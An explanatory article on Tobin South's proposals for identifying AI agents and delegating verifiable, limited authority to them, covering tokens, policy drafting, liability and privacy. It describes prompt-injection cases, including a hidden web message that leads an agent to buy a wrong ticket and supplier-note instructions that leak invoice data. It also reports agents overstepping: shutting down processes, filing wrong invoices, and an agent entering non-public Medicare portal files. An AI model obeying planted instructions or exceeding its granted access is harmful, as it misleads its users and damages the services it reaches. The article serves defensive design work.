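# Tobin South on identity and delegation for AI agents

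## The problem of unidentified agents and Alan Chan's proposals, 2024 to January 2025

Tobin South is a computer scientist who argues that an online service should be able to check whether it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. An AI agent here means an AI system that takes actions in outside services to pursue a goal for someone, such as booking a holiday or paying an invoice. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) sets out the full argument and proposes a technical design for these checks. The argument starts from work done in 2024 by Alan Chan, one of the paper's eight authors, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford.

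A request to a web service shows little about who or what composed it. A hotel's booking system may receive the same reservation request from a traveller or from an AI agent. If an agent sent it, the hotel may not know whose agent it is, or whom to ask to switch it off if it floods the system with malformed requests. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two more problems. An investigator may not know where to begin after an incident, and a customer may be unable to confirm that a system holds the safety certificate its owner advertises. Disclosure rules help only a little, because under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act a person may learn that the other party is an AI system, but not which one.

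The clues a service already has about who is using it are weak. An agent can put its name in its requests, but any attacker can copy the name. Internet addresses change, and several people may share one. A user account separates one customer's activity from another's, but it doesn't show whether the customer or the customer's agent is acting.

### Passwords, tokens and the calendar app

The web already has a way to let software act for a person. Suppose a user wants a calendar app to show her flights, but the airline keeps her itinerary behind a login. She could give the app her airline password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The app has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gains access to everything in the account, not just the itinerary. She can't cut off one app without changing the password, which cuts off every other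 app that uses it. A break-in at the app also exposes her password.

OAuth 2.0, the standard that Hardt edited, gives the app a token instead of the user's password. The app sends the user to an authorization server, a login service that the airline trusts. She logs in there, so the app never sees her password, and approves the app's request to read her itinerary. The server then issues the app an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope (here, reading the itinerary) and lifetime. The app presents the token to the airline, which checks it and returns the itinerary.

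That exchange involves both authentication and authorization. Authentication confirms who someone is, as when the user logs in. Authorization determines what an authenticated party may do, and here it consists of her approval and the limits that the token carries. OAuth 2.0 handles authorization, while a companion standard, OpenID Connect, handles authentication. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes the companion standard as a "simple identity layer on top of the OAuth 2.0 protocol". A service called the OpenID provider authenticates the user and issues an ID token, which other services can use to identify her. People use this kind of arrangement when they log in to an unrelated website with a Google account.

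If an AI agent replaces the calendar app, the token still works, which is part of the problem. A "client" in Hardt's sense is any application that makes requests for a user with her authorization, however it works inside. The calendar app does one predictable thing, but an agent with a loose instruction such as "sort out my trip" may do many. An airline that accepts the agent's token learns only that the user approved this client, not that a language model is choosing the requests or which of the model's many running copies is doing so. If the user instead logs the agent in as herself, which is called impersonation, the airline learns even less because it can't tell the agent from the user.

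### South's career

South came to the subject from privacy and security research. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025), supervised by Alex Pentland, brought together techniques for checking AI systems without exposing private data. It covers cryptographic proofs of claims about AI systems, confidential ways to run large language models, and credentials and access controls for agents. He defended it in April 2025, according to his website, and in the same month became head of AI agents and MCP at WorkOS, which sells login, permission and audit-log software to companies. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. According to WorkOS's *The Future of Agent Identity Is Already Here* (2025), the company's founder had read South's paper on agent identity and contacted him on Twitter.

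In June 2025 South became one of three founding co-chairs of a community group on AI and identity at the OpenID Foundation, the body behind OpenID Connect. The other two worked at the security company SGNL and at Amazon's cloud business. At the launch, *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI* (Tulshibagwale, South and Lombardo, 2025) explained that the group brings experts together and identifies gaps but writes no standards itself. The OpenID Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* page no longer lists South as a chair. He also advises research for Loyal Agents, a project of Stanford and the American organisation Consumer Reports that aims to make shopping and payment agents serve the consumer rather than the vendor. In December 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he works on MCP and agents.

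WorkOS gains commercially if businesses decide they must verify agents, and Anthropic, which introduced MCP and sells AI agents, gains if services let agents use them. At a conference in October 2025, South, then at WorkOS, said that nobody needs to reinvent identity for AI. That view suits WorkOS, which already sold identity software. But he and his co-authors had built on existing standards in January 2025, when he was still at MIT.

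### An identifier for every instance

Chan's 2024 proposal models IDs for AI systems on aircraft tail numbers. Much of what an inspector knows about one Boeing 747 holds for every 747, but a tail number identifies a particular plane and leads to its maintenance and incident history. Chan and colleagues likewise attached their IDs to instances. An instance is one running copy of a system, with its own user and interaction history; a single chat session is roughly one instance. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned, so a complaint that names only "ChatGPT" gives an investigator very little to work with.

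An ID under this proposal has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which in the simplest version joins a code for the system to a code for the instance. The attributes are any information that would help someone who deals with that instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a deployer (the company that runs the system for users) start with three: the system card, the developer's published description of the system; a database of incidents that involved the system; and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The list does not include a user identifier, which they thought might be appropriate only where the stakes are high, as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure. A service could therefore use the ID to find out which agent it is dealing with, and perhaps which company to contact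 about it, but often not which user the agent is acting for.

Chan and colleagues distinguish three attacks on IDs. In tampering, an attacker alters an ID on its way to the service. The encryption that already protects web traffic mostly prevents this. In ID spoofing, an attacker makes up an ID and attributes it to a reputable deployer, which the deployer can counter by signing its IDs cryptographically. In instance spoofing, an attacker attaches a genuine ID to their own instance. This is harder to prevent because the ID's signature is genuine too, so the ID has to be tied to the outputs of one instance. Chan and colleagues cite C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable claims of origin to images, text and other content, as an example of how this might work.

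Chan and his coauthors deliberately set aside whether the service has any reason to trust the deployer that wrote the ID, and whether the ID's attributes are true. They note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, so even a correct ID could have led to a document about an older model.

Their scam-call scenario shows how links between instances could help police trace agents back to a user. A user sets up an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly through different deployers, and each places calls through a telephone company. The company receives each sub-agent's ID, which names the deployer and links to the parent agent, and stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police get the call records, approach the deployers (with a warrant if necessary), and follow the links from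 child to parent until they reach the original agent and its user.

Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time here, since the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' addresses, if the telephone company kept them. The chain of IDs also breaks if one sub-agent runs with a deployer that issues none, unless the telephone company refuses service without one. The case for IDs is stronger in another of their scenarios, where an agent malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums and overload websites without its user noticing. Each site can revoke its own access token and block the agent, but the agent can continue elsewhere, and other sites can't use that token to identify it. With a common ID, several sites can report the agent to the same deployer, which can then shut it down, though it may ignore the reports.

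### What IDs would not stop

The most basic limit concerns people who run agents themselves, on their own or rented machines, because these agents have no deployer to issue them an ID. If services began to require IDs, these users would be locked out or pushed towards a commercial deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest something like Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that automated the certificates behind secure websites, but they leave the details to later work. The analogy may not hold, because a website certificate confirms control of a domain, which a machine can test automatically, while claims about a self-run agent's behaviour or its parent agent are much harder to test from outside.

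People can also lend IDs, or use one to obtain something and pass it on, as some adults do when they buy alcohol for minors. Fear of a damaged reputation may discourage lending, but it doesn't deter people from passing on what they obtain. A user can also avoid the link to a parent instance by manually copying the old conversation into a new one.

IDs could also lead to false accusations. If they became common before they became hard to fake, an attacker's agent could send spam or carry out a cyberattack under somebody else's ID, and the innocent user might lack the money or expertise to show where the system had failed. Chan and colleagues conclude that an ID should be neither the only evidence in an investigation nor conclusive evidence. They also raise privacy risks, which later critics of agent identity emphasize much more.

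They therefore recommend only limited experiments, in settings where an AI system can have a large effect on the world, such as financial transactions and contact with real people. A payment service, for example, might slow down requests without an ID, but it should still accept them.

### From IDs to infrastructure

In January 2025, the same month as South's paper, Chan published a broader proposal, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, with a partly different group. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) treat IDs as one kind of what they call agent infrastructure, meaning systems and protocols outside agents that shape their interactions and effects. They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect everyone who uses the road, however well trained. In this analogy, most AI safety research is like driver training, which works on the individual driver. Such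 research cannot by itself settle how agents from different makers will deal with one another, and a company may want further assurance before it relies on an agent that an attacker can still trick.

They sort the infrastructure by three functions. Attribution connects actions and information to particular agents, users or other parties. Interaction covers how agents deal with others, including separate channels for agent traffic, layers that let a person review and reject an agent's actions, and protocols for communicating and making binding commitments. Response deals with problems after they occur, through incident reports and rollbacks that undo an agent's actions. The functions support each other. For instance, a website with a separate channel for agents can require IDs there without requiring them from human visitors or older software that has none.

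Attribution bears most on South's argument, and the later paper separates elements of it that the 2024 proposal had combined. Identity binding connects an agent, or its actions, to a legally recognised person or company by first authenticating the person and then linking that identity to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for legal action, much as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver without making the name public. The name could also belong to someone other than the user, such as an employer or insurer who might answer for what the agent does.

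Certification covers an agent's properties, which might include the tools it can reach, how it handles sensitive data, or how much autonomy its user has given it. The infrastructure has to let others verify these claims and let the issuer revoke them. An agent ID identifies a particular instance of an agent and can include both its certificates and the identity bound to it.

The separation is useful because each piece can exist without the others. A bank could know that an agent has a real, reachable owner without knowing whether the agent is reliable, or hold an excellent certificate for an agent whose owner it could never find. Chan and colleagues also use the distinction to explain why OAuth tokens fall short as IDs. A token belongs to one service, so nobody can use it to track an agent across services or to link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

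Each piece has weaknesses. Users can strip identity information from metadata. Attackers can steal an ID, and if they see which services an agent uses, they can plant malicious instructions there. Certification has a discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy practices but often carried out no checks. In 2009, Benjamin Edelman found evidence that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Some claims about agents may also be impossible to verify, and certifying them would only give false comfort.

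Adoption is a problem for all of these proposals, and a worse one for IDs than for most. A company can install a review layer or a rollback mechanism alone and benefit immediately, whereas an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Dominant firms may not want their rivals' IDs to be recognised. A bad standard can also become very hard to replace. For example, networks announce routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol, which has no built-in check that an announcement is true. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

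Chan and colleagues do not present their proposals as a complete solution. They write that identity binding does not by itself resolve who is liable for what an agent does. They also do not work out how a user would grant authority to an agent, or how a service would check the limits of that authority when it receives a request. Their scheme treats permissions mainly as claims that someone might put on a certificate.

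## A design for delegating authority to an agent, January 2025

In January 2025, South and colleagues supplied these missing steps with an approach they call authenticated delegation, in which a user gives an agent authority in a form that others can verify.

### Three linked tokens

The user first logs in to her OpenID provider as usual. She then registers the agent there, much as OAuth 2.0 applications already register with login services, so that anyone who later encounters the agent can ask the provider about it. She might not notice this step, because a vendor such as OpenAI could register each new assistant in the background. Next she signs a delegation token, which authorizes the agent to do certain tasks for her. The agent presents its credentials to a service, which checks them before granting access.

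Those credentials are three tokens. One is the user's ordinary ID token from OpenID Connect, which the provider signs. South and colleagues allow it to be based on anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity, so in the weakest case a service learns only that somebody controls a certain mailbox.

The agent-ID token describes the agent, with anything from a unique identifier to full system documentation, including the agent's known limitations. To show why limitations matter, South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal gives the agent the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If an agent-ID token had listed the limitation, the portal could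 have requested human review of the video.

The new element is the delegation token, which contains the scope of the user's permission and the conditions under which the token stays valid, such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation. It may also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address for logs. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance through a hash of each, a short string that changes if the token changes. The user signs all of this, so raising a spending limit or substituting another agent's ID would invalidate the signature. A service that trusts the provider checks the signature, confirms that the user's and the agent's ID tokens are both valid, and compares the request with the scope.

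The paper's main text has the user sign the delegation token, but an appendix suggests that the provider could issue it. Most people don't keep signing keys, so if the user signs, an app or device would have to hold a key for them. If the provider issues the token, a dishonest or hacked provider could issue a delegation that the user never approved.

The links between the tokens also don't prevent instance spoofing, because an attacker might copy a genuine set and attach it to a different agent. Signing the agent's output together with its ID would help, but South and colleagues point out that any later change to the output, even a harmless one, would then invalidate the ID.

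### Verifiable Credentials as an alternative

OpenID Connect can be cumbersome for an agent that visits many sites, because the user may have to authorize it separately at each one. South and colleagues compare this to logging in to one account after another when setting up a new email client. The provider also handles every login, so it can see which sites the agent logs in to. An agent could skip the sign-in and present only its delegation token, but the service would then have less assurance that the token is still current.

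Verifiable Credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), avoid some of these problems. An issuer signs a set of claims about a person or an agent, and the holder presents them directly to whoever needs them. An employer might sign a credential that lets an agent order office supplies, and a supplier could check the signature without contacting a central login service. The holder can also reveal only the claims that a transaction requires.

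South and colleagues consider Verifiable Credentials more private than OpenID Connect and perhaps simpler. But OpenID Connect has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting each one to a particular service, and developers would have to rebuild these functions for credentials. They therefore favour combining the two, for example by putting a Verifiable Credential inside an agent-ID token. Services that support only OpenID Connect could process the token as usual, and others could read the extra claims. South and colleagues are fairly open about choosing early deployment over the better privacy design.

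### Turning an instruction into a rule

South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which specifies what an agent may do ("draft a financial report"), from resource scoping, which specifies the files, databases, websites and tools it may use. They build on resource scoping because ordinary software can enforce it. If an administrator makes a folder read-only, the server rejects every attempt to write to it. Task scoping is harder to enforce because it requires judgement about, for example, whether opening a particular spreadsheet is part of drafting a financial report.

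The easiest option for users would be to state the limits in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Plain language can also express exceptions and nuances that formal rules handle badly. However, a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different settings. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads (prompt injection) and so make the agent ignore limits that exist only in its prompt.

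In the paper's compromise, a language model drafts the rule, the user approves it, and conventional software enforces it. In its example, a user writes that an agent may read and edit the folders about "projectAlpha" but may not open financial folders. The model finds the relevant folders and writes a formal policy that lists them and denies access to "financials2023". The user corrects the policy if necessary and approves it. After that, the model does not affect which folders the agent can open. A policy can also require the user to decide on any request that it neither allows nor forbids.

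Such a list can go out of date. If a colleague later puts the project's budget in a new folder, the old policy may not treat it as financial. South and colleagues call this contextual drift and don't offer a fix.

### Errors in drafting and approval

The January 2025 paper did not test how well language models translate instructions into rules, but it warned that users might miss subtle errors, especially in long policies, and that an attacker might manipulate the drafting model. Researchers have since tested the translation step, with very mixed results.

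Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a language model turn 372 written access policies into executable code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results passed every check. The pass rate was 50.3% with a system that first split each sentence into parts, such as the person, the action and the condition, and then tested and repaired the code. The checks were strict and included code style, so many of the failures would not have been dangerous, but others would have been, and those are easy to overlook. With a single prompt, the model dropped qualifiers such as "for their team" and turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. It also got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong, in some cases by writing code that compiled but contained no active prohibition.

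Models do much better on narrower tasks. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) tested them on vague help-desk requests such as "I need access to our GitLab", where the model has to work out which server the person means. The best models reached 96.9% accuracy in small networks. Some fell below 20% in larger ones, but when they were given only the relevant part of the network, accuracy rose to as much as 98.7%. A permission to buy one ticket from one airline is probably closer to this favourable case than to a hospital's access policy.

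A second check by a language model also helps. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model compared drafted rules with the original sentences and found 94.6% of 650 errors the researchers inserted, such as a rule covering a whole patient record when the sentence mentioned only one field. It was less useful for catching the most common real error, where the drafting model recorded a permission or duty in a form that left no rule to compare.

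The last safeguard is the user's approval, and people are not very good at deciding what to approve. South and colleagues expected frequent requests to cause "prompt fatigue", where users approve without reading, and hoped that rules set in advance would handle most routine decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version of this idea on 113 people without software backgrounds. Some decided whether to approve each of an agent's actions individually, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. Everyone then supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

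The block rate for those seven actions was about 20 percentage points lower among the people with standing rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. In this group, people approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The categories were much broader than a limit of $800 at one airline, so the experiment doesn't show that specific rules would fail. But it suggests that many people will put off a decision even when the software lets them make it in advance.

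Poor prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A policy drafted in a formal language could easily have the same fault, since a user may see correct-looking code and not know what it permits.

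South's design requires plain-language input, formal rules and predictable enforcement together. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems for user permissions and found that none fully combined low user effort, formally grounded rules and enforcement without AI judgement. Several came close, so the combination may be feasible, but it had not been fully achieved by mid-2026.

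South, Marro and colleagues (2025) anticipated part of this criticism in *Position*, a revised version for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, which lists unreliable translation among the objections to their proposal. They reply that even an imperfect system would bring immediate security benefits and give others something to refine. This is persuasive when the alternative is to give an agent the user's password, but less so if a user approves a rule that is too broad and then stops watching the agent because she thinks the rule protects her.

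### An invented example: the $800 ticket

Suppose that Maya needs to fly to Denver. She tells her agent that it may spend up to $800 at Northfield Air, a fictional airline, before Friday. A language model drafts a rule that permits purchases from the airline, sets the limit at $800 and expires at midnight on Thursday. Maya notices that the draft allows $800 per purchase, which would let the agent buy two $750 tickets. She changes the limit to $800 in total and signs the delegation token. Northfield Air already has her card on file, so the agent never receives the card number.

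On Wednesday the agent tries to buy a $750 ticket to Denver. The airline verifies the tokens, confirms that the purchase is within the scope and accepts it. The airline also has to record that only $50 remains, because the signed token doesn't change when the agent spends money. If the agent had requested a $950 ticket, the airline would have refused.

A purchase at another travel site fails as well. Maya's token covers only Northfield Air, so a site that checks it will refuse the purchase. If the site doesn't check tokens, the agent still has no card number to enter. If it had one, Maya would depend on every site to respect a limit she set elsewhere. South and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, when a rule applies in another company's system, that company has to enforce it.

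Now suppose the agent hasn't bought anything yet. On Wednesday it reads a travel page where an attacker has hidden a message saying that the conference has moved to Dallas. The agent buys a $700 non-refundable ticket to Dallas from Northfield Air. The tokens are valid, the price is below the limit and the deadline hasn't passed, so the airline accepts the purchase, and Maya has paid for a ticket she can't use.

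South and colleagues claim that permissions constrain the harm an agent can do even if it is "tricked or misaligned". The example gives this claim limited support. The attacker could not make the agent spend more than $800 or send the money to another seller, whereas an agent with Maya's card number might have spent up to the card's limit. The cap would also hold if the agent had misread the date or was pursuing its own goal, because the airline's check doesn't depend on why the agent made the request. But the check limits only how much money can be lost and which seller can receive it. The paper's abstract also describes the work as a step towards agents that "perform only appropriate actions", and a spending limit can't establish whether a purchase is appropriate.

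Maya could have narrowed the scope by adding Denver as the destination. The airline would then have refused the Dallas ticket, provided its system could check destinations against the token. She could also have added a date, a departure time and a maximum number of stops. Each condition rules out some mistakes but also removes a choice she wanted the agent to make. If she specifies the exact flight, she has done most of the work herself. The safety of this design therefore depends heavily on how much discretion the user wants to delegate, and it helps least with open-ended tasks.

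Money is also unusually easy to limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the email tool and approved the recipient. The request breaks her instructions only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

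They also asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional approval prompt, people approved 55% of the bad requests. With a display that explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24.2%. The researchers also built a monitor that recorded where the contents of each file came from and blocked suspicious actions. For one agent, it cut the share of violations that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%.

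Software that follows an agent's whole task from outside can catch more than a check on each separate request would. But a service that receives a delegation token usually sees only the requests that reach it, so Northfield Air cannot know that its customer's agent has just read a false message on another website.

### Comparison with Chan's IDs

Chan's 2024 proposal would let Northfield Air identify the instance trying to buy the ticket, but the ID would not necessarily show that the instance acts for Maya, and it would not show that she had approved the purchase. A delegation token ties the agent to its principal, the person it acts for, and to the limits she set, but the airline can learn little from the token alone about whether the agent is reliable. South's design uses both kinds of information, since its agent-ID token can carry the attributes that Chan and colleagues proposed. Because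 Chan worked on both papers, it is reasonable to treat the second as an extension of the first.

They differ more on whether services should be able to recognize the same agent in different places. Chan and colleagues object that OAuth tokens don't link an agent's activity across services. South's design could overcome this objection, depending on the kind of identifier used. South and colleagues distinguish local identifiers, which work only within one provider's domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. With a global identifier, an airline and a hotel that both receive floods of faulty requests could find out that the same agent sent them.

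But the paper also recommends a privacy measure that would prevent this. Under OpenID Connect, a provider can give each service a different pseudonym for the same agent, so that services can't combine their records to track it across the web. Maya might welcome that if the services were advertisers, but the airline and the hotel would need the provider's help to discover that they had the same problem. The paper presents both options without saying when a service should be able to make the connection itself.

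## The argument from identity to accountability and liability, 2025

In 2025 South also presented agent identity as a basis for accountability. Agents often act under a user's own login, so a service's logs don't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A credential that names both the agent and the user lets the service record which of them acted, and employers, investigators or courts can then use that record to decide who is responsible. The argument is technically sound but legally less certain, because people may know whose agent caused harm and still disagree about who should pay for it.

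### Impersonation and the audit log

Suppose an accountant, Daniel, lets an agent use his login to his company's finance system, and the agent approves a fake invoice. The log shows only that Daniel approved it. If he says he never saw the invoice, the log can't confirm or disprove this. While at WorkOS, South described the problem in an interview for iTNews Asia's *When AI agents act, who is legally responsible?*. He said an agent often uses a company's systems in a way that is "indistinguishable from you personally taking that action", which creates "massive accountability blind spots". He compared this to the early web, where developers spent decades adding security they had left out at the start.

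Companies can instead give software its own login, called a service account, but then the log may identify only the software and not the person who instructed it. According to WorkOS's summary of his October 2025 conference talk, South placed agents somewhere between users and service accounts. He said that his own agents had shut down random processes while coding and filed incorrect invoices. A company therefore needs to know when an agent approved an invoice or merged a change into its code. Knowing this is useful even without a lawsuit, since a finance team could recheck every agent-approved invoice before paying it.

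*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper that South edited for the OpenID Foundation, explains how a token can identify the user and the agent separately. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are signed sets of named fields. The "sub" (subject) field can identify the user, and the "act" (actor) field can identify the agent. If Daniel's agent had its own credential, its request would arrive with Daniel in "sub" and the agent in "act". The finance system would check the signature and the agent's permissions, then log both identifiers.

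The system might also let Daniel approve invoices up to $50,000 but his agent only up to $500, and it can block the agent without locking Daniel out.

None of this works if the log drops the "act" field, or if the field identifies only a product that thousands of people use. Nor does it work for agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would. South and his co-authors write that a service can hardly tell such an agent's actions from the user's. One example is OpenAI's Operator, which kept the user's login in the browser's cookies. They say this is insecure and limits the user's ability to revoke the agent's access or audit its actions.

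Even a perfect log leaves out what Daniel told the agent. If he had instructed it to approve the fake invoice, "act" would still show the agent. An investigator would need the agent's conversation history, which the company that runs the agent may hold. South told iTNews Asia that to protect innocent users from blame, every action should be "stamped with both the bot's identity and the human who authorised it". The stamp shows that Daniel didn't approve the invoice himself, but it also ties him to the agent that did, and whether that helps him depends on the law.

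### Authority and its limits

The July 2025 version of the paper includes a legal analysis that begins with the law of agency, which determines when a person (the principal) is legally responsible for the actions of someone they authorized to act for them (the agent). This law developed for human agents, and South and colleagues acknowledge that courts may find it hard to apply ideas such as intent and consent to autonomous software.

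They focus on apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a principal can be responsible for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had authority for it, even if the principal never gave that authority. Suppose Maya, who set an $800 limit at the fictional Northfield Air, had instead given her agent her password, and the agent bought a $950 ticket. The airline would see an ordinary purchase from her account, and if a court applied the doctrine, she might have to pay. A delegation token protects Maya here because it shows the airline the $800 limit, so the airline could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent could spend $950.

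The token does the opposite with the $700 ticket to Dallas, which Maya's agent bought because of a hidden message on a travel page. The airline now has signed proof that she authorized purchases of up to $800. Without the token, she might have argued that somebody had misused her account. The token therefore moves risk to the airline for purchases outside the scope and to the user for purchases within it. That may be a reasonable rule for ordinary commerce, but it is hard on people who approve broad permissions without much thought, and Yan's experiment suggests there are many of them.

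South and colleagues promise in their lay summary that a service can confirm that an agent is "acting on your behalf, not rogue". In the Dallas case, the agent has Maya's authority but still acts against her wishes. A token proves that she authorized the agent, but gives the airline no way to detect that it is acting against her wishes. If the token included the optional summary of the agent's goal, and that summary mentioned Denver, Maya could argue that the airline should have noticed. The paper suggests such summaries as a way for services to guide agents, which is different from a duty to check every purchase against them.

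The token also doesn't settle how much responsibility the developer bears. Maya could say that the developer sold her an agent that obeyed a stranger's message. The developer could reply that she chose a broad rule, or that the attacker is to blame. A court would want to know what the agent read, how well the developer had protected it against such messages, and what the developer had told its customers. An agent-ID token that listed the weakness would show that the developer knew about it, but the developer could cite the same entry as a warning to users. The legal analysis in South's paper offers no rule for dividing liability between user and developer.

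### Electronic contracts and human oversight

South and colleagues next cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts that 49 US states have adopted. They say the act encourages parties to agree on security procedures. If one party skips an agreed procedure that would have caught an error, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of the error. They argue that a verifiable chain of authority is the digital equivalent of such a procedure.

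This fits some cases well. If Maya and Northfield Air had agreed that the airline would check tokens, and it sold her agent a $950 ticket without checking, she would have a good argument for getting her money back. But the parties have to agree to the procedure first, and it has to be one that would have caught the error, so agreeing to check tokens would not have helped with the Dallas ticket.

The act also offers relief to an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with an automated system that gives them no reasonable way to correct it. This seems to cover a person who types "11" tickets instead of "1" on a website. It is less clear that the rule covers Maya, because her agent did the buying and she made no mistake on the airline's website herself.

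South and colleagues also connect their design to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. They argue that delegation tokens make the human role explicit, since others can establish when and under what conditions someone authorized the agent. A token is useful evidence of permission, but it doesn't show that anyone oversaw the agent afterward. South and his co-authors are more cautious in the white paper, where they note that the act calls for effective oversight but that nobody can approve each of the thousands of decisions a person's agents might make in a day.

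### The Air Canada ruling

In 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for information its online chatbot had given. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's own digital infrastructure. South and colleagues take the case as a sign that companies may be liable for their AI agents, which is fair. Their further claim that it highlights a growing need for mechanisms like theirs is much weaker. The dispute was about whether Air Canada was liable for its chatbot, and the tribunal decided it without any agent credential because the chatbot was already known to be the airline's.

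Identity adds more when an agent uses somebody else's service. If an unidentified agent reserves 40 hotel rooms and no guests arrive, the hotel may have nobody to bill. Identity also helps when a user denies having sent an agent, or when several employees share an account and each says another gave the instruction. In these cases, a token contains the facts in dispute.

### The privacy objection

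The records that help an investigator trace an agent also let others track its user. Suppose Maya's agent compares pharmacies, requests an appointment at a fertility clinic and looks for a divorce lawyer. If it logs in to each site through her provider, the provider learns a lot about her without reading any messages. South and colleagues warn that providers could build detailed profiles of people's behaviour by collecting usage statistics or requiring services to share logs.

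They also suggest that AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as OpenID providers for their own agents. This would be convenient, since users would notice no change. But one company could then hold a user's instructions to her agent, her verified identity and a list of the services the agent logged in to.

Services would also learn more about their users. From a delegation token with an $800 limit, Northfield Air could see how much Maya is prepared to pay and offer her agent a $790 fare instead of a $650 one. South and colleagues also propose that websites that now block bots could admit agents acting for verified people. Someone who reads such a site anonymously in her own browser might then have to identify herself before she could send an agent to read it.

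One reply is to give each service a different pseudonym for the agent, but the provider can still connect the pseudonyms because it created them. Pseudonyms also achieve little when the booking requires the traveller's name.

Selective disclosure through Verifiable Credentials goes further, because it doesn't need a central provider. The white paper also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it has permission to see medical data without revealing its identity. In principle, Maya's agent could prove that $750 is within her limit without disclosing the limit, but somebody would still have to track what it had already spent. South and his co-authors say that fitting these techniques into existing identity standards and regulation remains a significant challenge.

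These methods can greatly reduce the number of organizations that know who an agent's user is. But even with better cryptography, somebody, perhaps the issuer of the credential, has to keep the user's name if a victim is to have any way of reaching them, and users have to trust that party to refuse improper requests for it.

### Alternative views

South and colleagues list other objections under the heading "Alternative Views". The design may add friction that slows innovation and discourages adoption. Its reliance on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect could further entrench large identity providers. Models may translate users' instructions into rules unreliably, as later tests confirmed. The design may also scale poorly across many organizations and AI vendors, so that smaller developers prefer lighter, improvised solutions. Critics might therefore favour decentralized identity, more flexible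 permissions, or human oversight without rigid tokens.

South and colleagues reply to all of these objections that even an imperfect system helps. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about friction, because a service could start with payments and exempt casual browsing. It also partly answers the objection about scaling, since a single company can use such tokens internally before anyone else does.

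It does not answer the concern about entrenchment well. If most agents come to depend on a few providers, those providers will have less reason to support a more private alternative, and services already built around them will have less reason to switch. An early version with weak privacy could therefore make a more private one harder to adopt.

### The Medicare portal incident, June 2026

A 2026 incident in Australia is a rough test of how much identification would help in practice. On June 19, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Stone (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the agent's task was to find figures on medicine spending. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it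 accessed both public and non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had accessed patient records.

People disagree about whether this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived copies of the site suggest the agent may simply have gone where the site directed it. By late September neither side had released the agent's activity logs. But government documents from November show that security staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed a vulnerability on September 15.

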